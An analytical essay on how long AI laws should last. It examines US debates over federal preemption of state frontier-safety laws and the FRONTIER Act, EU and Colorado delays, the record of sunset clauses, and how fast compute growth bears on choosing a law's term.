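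The two camps therefore disagree more about whether Congress or the states can keep up with AI than about AI itself. Opponents of preemption have better evidence, since California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier safety laws by July 2026 and Congress had passed none. But states lack the federal government's technical staff and national security powers, and companies may find it difficult to follow many different sets of rules.

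Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, treats fast AI progress as a reason both to start federal work now and to leave room for later state laws. He thinks AI could have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Since the federal government can't build expertise in a few months, he wants it to begin now, and he considers the draft bill's rules for developers the best yet proposed in Congress. But he opposes the bill as written because it would block state laws from 2027 to 2029. As risks become harder to deny, he expects states to pass laws that were politically impossible in 2026. If Congress then failed to improve its own law, the country could be left with an inadequate framework from 2026.

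Bullock also shows that a government may regulate AI even without an AI law. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used its export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, he writes, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The powers were designed for other purposes, and the company had no established procedure for contesting the decision. The risk of such improvised measures is a drawback of waiting for a better law.

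The draft's freeze also depended on a prediction about how developers work. The draft separated state laws about development, meaning everything a developer does to a model before deployment, from laws about what happens afterwards. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, many state laws don't separate the two. For example, a state might require chatbots to be safe for children, and a company might be able to comply only by training its model differently. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, so the freeze could have reached well beyond laws on catastrophic risk. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

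### From a ceiling to a floor

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, took over the draft's safety rules. It narrowed the preemption clause to new state duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. In its July summary of the bill, Lori Trahan's office mentioned no expiry date for this clause.

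On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

A federal floor leaves states free to respond if the federal rules prove too weak, but it doesn't help if they prove too strict. Choosing a floor therefore assumes that overly lenient rules would do more harm than overly strict ones. The version introduced in July also lets officials raise the bill's coverage thresholds but not lower them. If Trahan keeps both features, the federal government could exempt more developers over time while states added duties.

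Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days, so the first two are clearly stricter on that point. A law that required fewer audits but had government inspectors carry them out would be harder to rank. Technology companies would also still face different rules in different states, which they hoped preemption would end.

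The midterm elections in November 2026 made a strict federal ceiling less likely. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat elected chair of the House Democratic caucus in November, would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

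In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December. By early December, Congress had enacted neither preemption nor federal safety rules for frontier developers. At a three-speaker panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers, the CCIA's president, expected Congress to make some progress but doubted that the result would be comprehensive. Keith reports that Fiefia planned to bring back his Utah bill in the next session.

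### Delays in Europe and Colorado

Governments also delay AI rules for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty about AI, as the EU did with its Digital Omnibus. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but this amending regulation, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that it also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

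The main official reason was that the technical standards were late. Companies need these standards to turn broad requirements, such as adequate accuracy, into things they can measure. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The drafters had therefore wrongly forecast how quickly committees could write standards. Slower AI progress would not have helped much, since a standard for testing hiring software takes time to negotiate even if the software stays the same.

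The Omnibus also shows how quickly lawmakers can act when a harm is obvious. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That gave companies a little over four months to comply.

Lobbying probably also affected the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause. But missing standards would have caused real problems even for companies that supported the Act, so the lobbying doesn't prove that the official reason was a pretext. A better test of that reason is whether the length of the delay matched the missing work. The Commission originally proposed starting the duties a fixed time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as a final deadline. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates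 instead, which are easier for companies to plan around but mean the duties could begin before the standards are finished.

In Colorado, the evidence points more towards pressure from industry and the federal government. The state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC complained the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements. When Polis signed, xAI and the Justice Department had already sued over the original law, but no court had ruled.

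Some critics of Colorado's original law reasonably complained that it was complicated and expensive to follow. But little of the dispute was about how fast AI would improve. The law never took effect, so waiting produced almost no evidence about whether it worked. If the state had applied it first to a few large employers, legislators could have judged its costs and benefits before replacing it.

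In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their plans partly to align with the Trump administration. No test result or finished standard would show when to end a delay made for diplomatic reasons.

### What happens to laws with an expiry date

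A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which is supposed to make lawmakers reconsider the law. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws suit new and uncertain risks because lawmakers can commit for a short time and use what they learn.

The record of sunset laws is less encouraging. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976, which set expiry dates for state agencies, and 35 other states followed within about five years. When Richard Kearney surveyed the states in 1990, about a third of them had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and most agencies survived them. The reviews led to some useful reforms, but an expiry date didn't guarantee a serious examination.

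Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) warns that renewal can also attract lobbying. Congress has repeatedly extended tax breaks for a year or two at a time, and each deadline gives the companies that benefit another reason to donate and lobby.

The closest precedent for a three-year freeze on state AI laws is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, partly because the industry was young and nobody knew how it would develop. Congress renewed the ban several times, let it lapse for about a year in 2003 and 2004, and made it permanent in 2016, when the industry was no longer young. The precedent shows that a temporary freeze can become permanent if a well-organised industry wants to keep it. It can't show whether a freeze on AI laws would do harm, because internet taxes pose none of the dangers that worry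 AI safety groups.

Useful laws can also lapse because of unrelated disputes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about threats without breaking competition law, had a ten-year term. The Great American AI Act draft would have extended it to 2035. Political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had little to do with whether information sharing worked, but Roll Call reports that they helped hold up a long-term renewal.

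Besides prompting a review, an expiry date means that a law's supporters must win a vote to keep it, whereas opponents of a permanent law must win a vote to end it. Under the June draft, AI companies would have had to win a vote to keep preemption, and safety groups would have had to win one to keep the audits. Having both provisions expire on the same date would give the two sides a reason to bargain, but a future Congress could still renew only one.

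### Choosing the length

Fast progress seems to be a reason for short terms. At Epoch AI's estimate of 5.2 months per doubling, training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months and a hundredfold in about 35. Over the term of a three-year clause, it would therefore grow slightly more than a hundredfold, roughly the past increase from one GPT generation to the next. If better methods also make training three times more efficient each year, the combined gain doubles about every three months and exceeds 3,000-fold in three years.

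Officials can't match that pace. If the Great American AI Act draft had set a 17-month term, the law would have expired after one required round of audits. The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, longer than the three years the American draft's main provisions would have lasted. A term short enough to keep up with the technology could leave lawmakers debating renewal almost constantly, with little evidence about how the law had worked.

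Different parts of a law can expire at different times. A new agency needs several years to hire experts and learn its job, so ending its authority after three years would waste much of that effort. Incident reports also become more useful as they accumulate. A compute threshold or a ban on state laws goes out of date much faster. The FRONTIER Act sets very short terms for its most intrusive power. If officials find that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order to restrict it lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90. Officials need a new finding to renew a final order.

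The term should also reflect which mistake would be worse. Unnecessary safety duties would mainly waste money until they expired or Congress repealed them, while a mistaken freeze on state laws could harm people before Congress ended it. That favours a shorter term for the freeze than for the duties, but the June draft gave both three years.

A law could expire on an event instead of a date. For example, a freeze on state rules might lapse if federal auditors had not started work within 18 months, or if a model showed dangerous capabilities on an agreed test. The freeze would last only as long as the conditions that justified it. But companies and officials would argue about whether the event had occurred, and a badly chosen test could miss the danger that mattered.

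The June draft included a forecasting requirement that could improve such choices, but it covered only jobs. According to Lori Trahan's office, the Labor Department would have to forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI two, four and eight years ahead. It would also have to publish ranges instead of single numbers, keep a public archive and check its accuracy. The draft did not require similar forecasts of what AI models would be able to do when its own three-year terms ran out.
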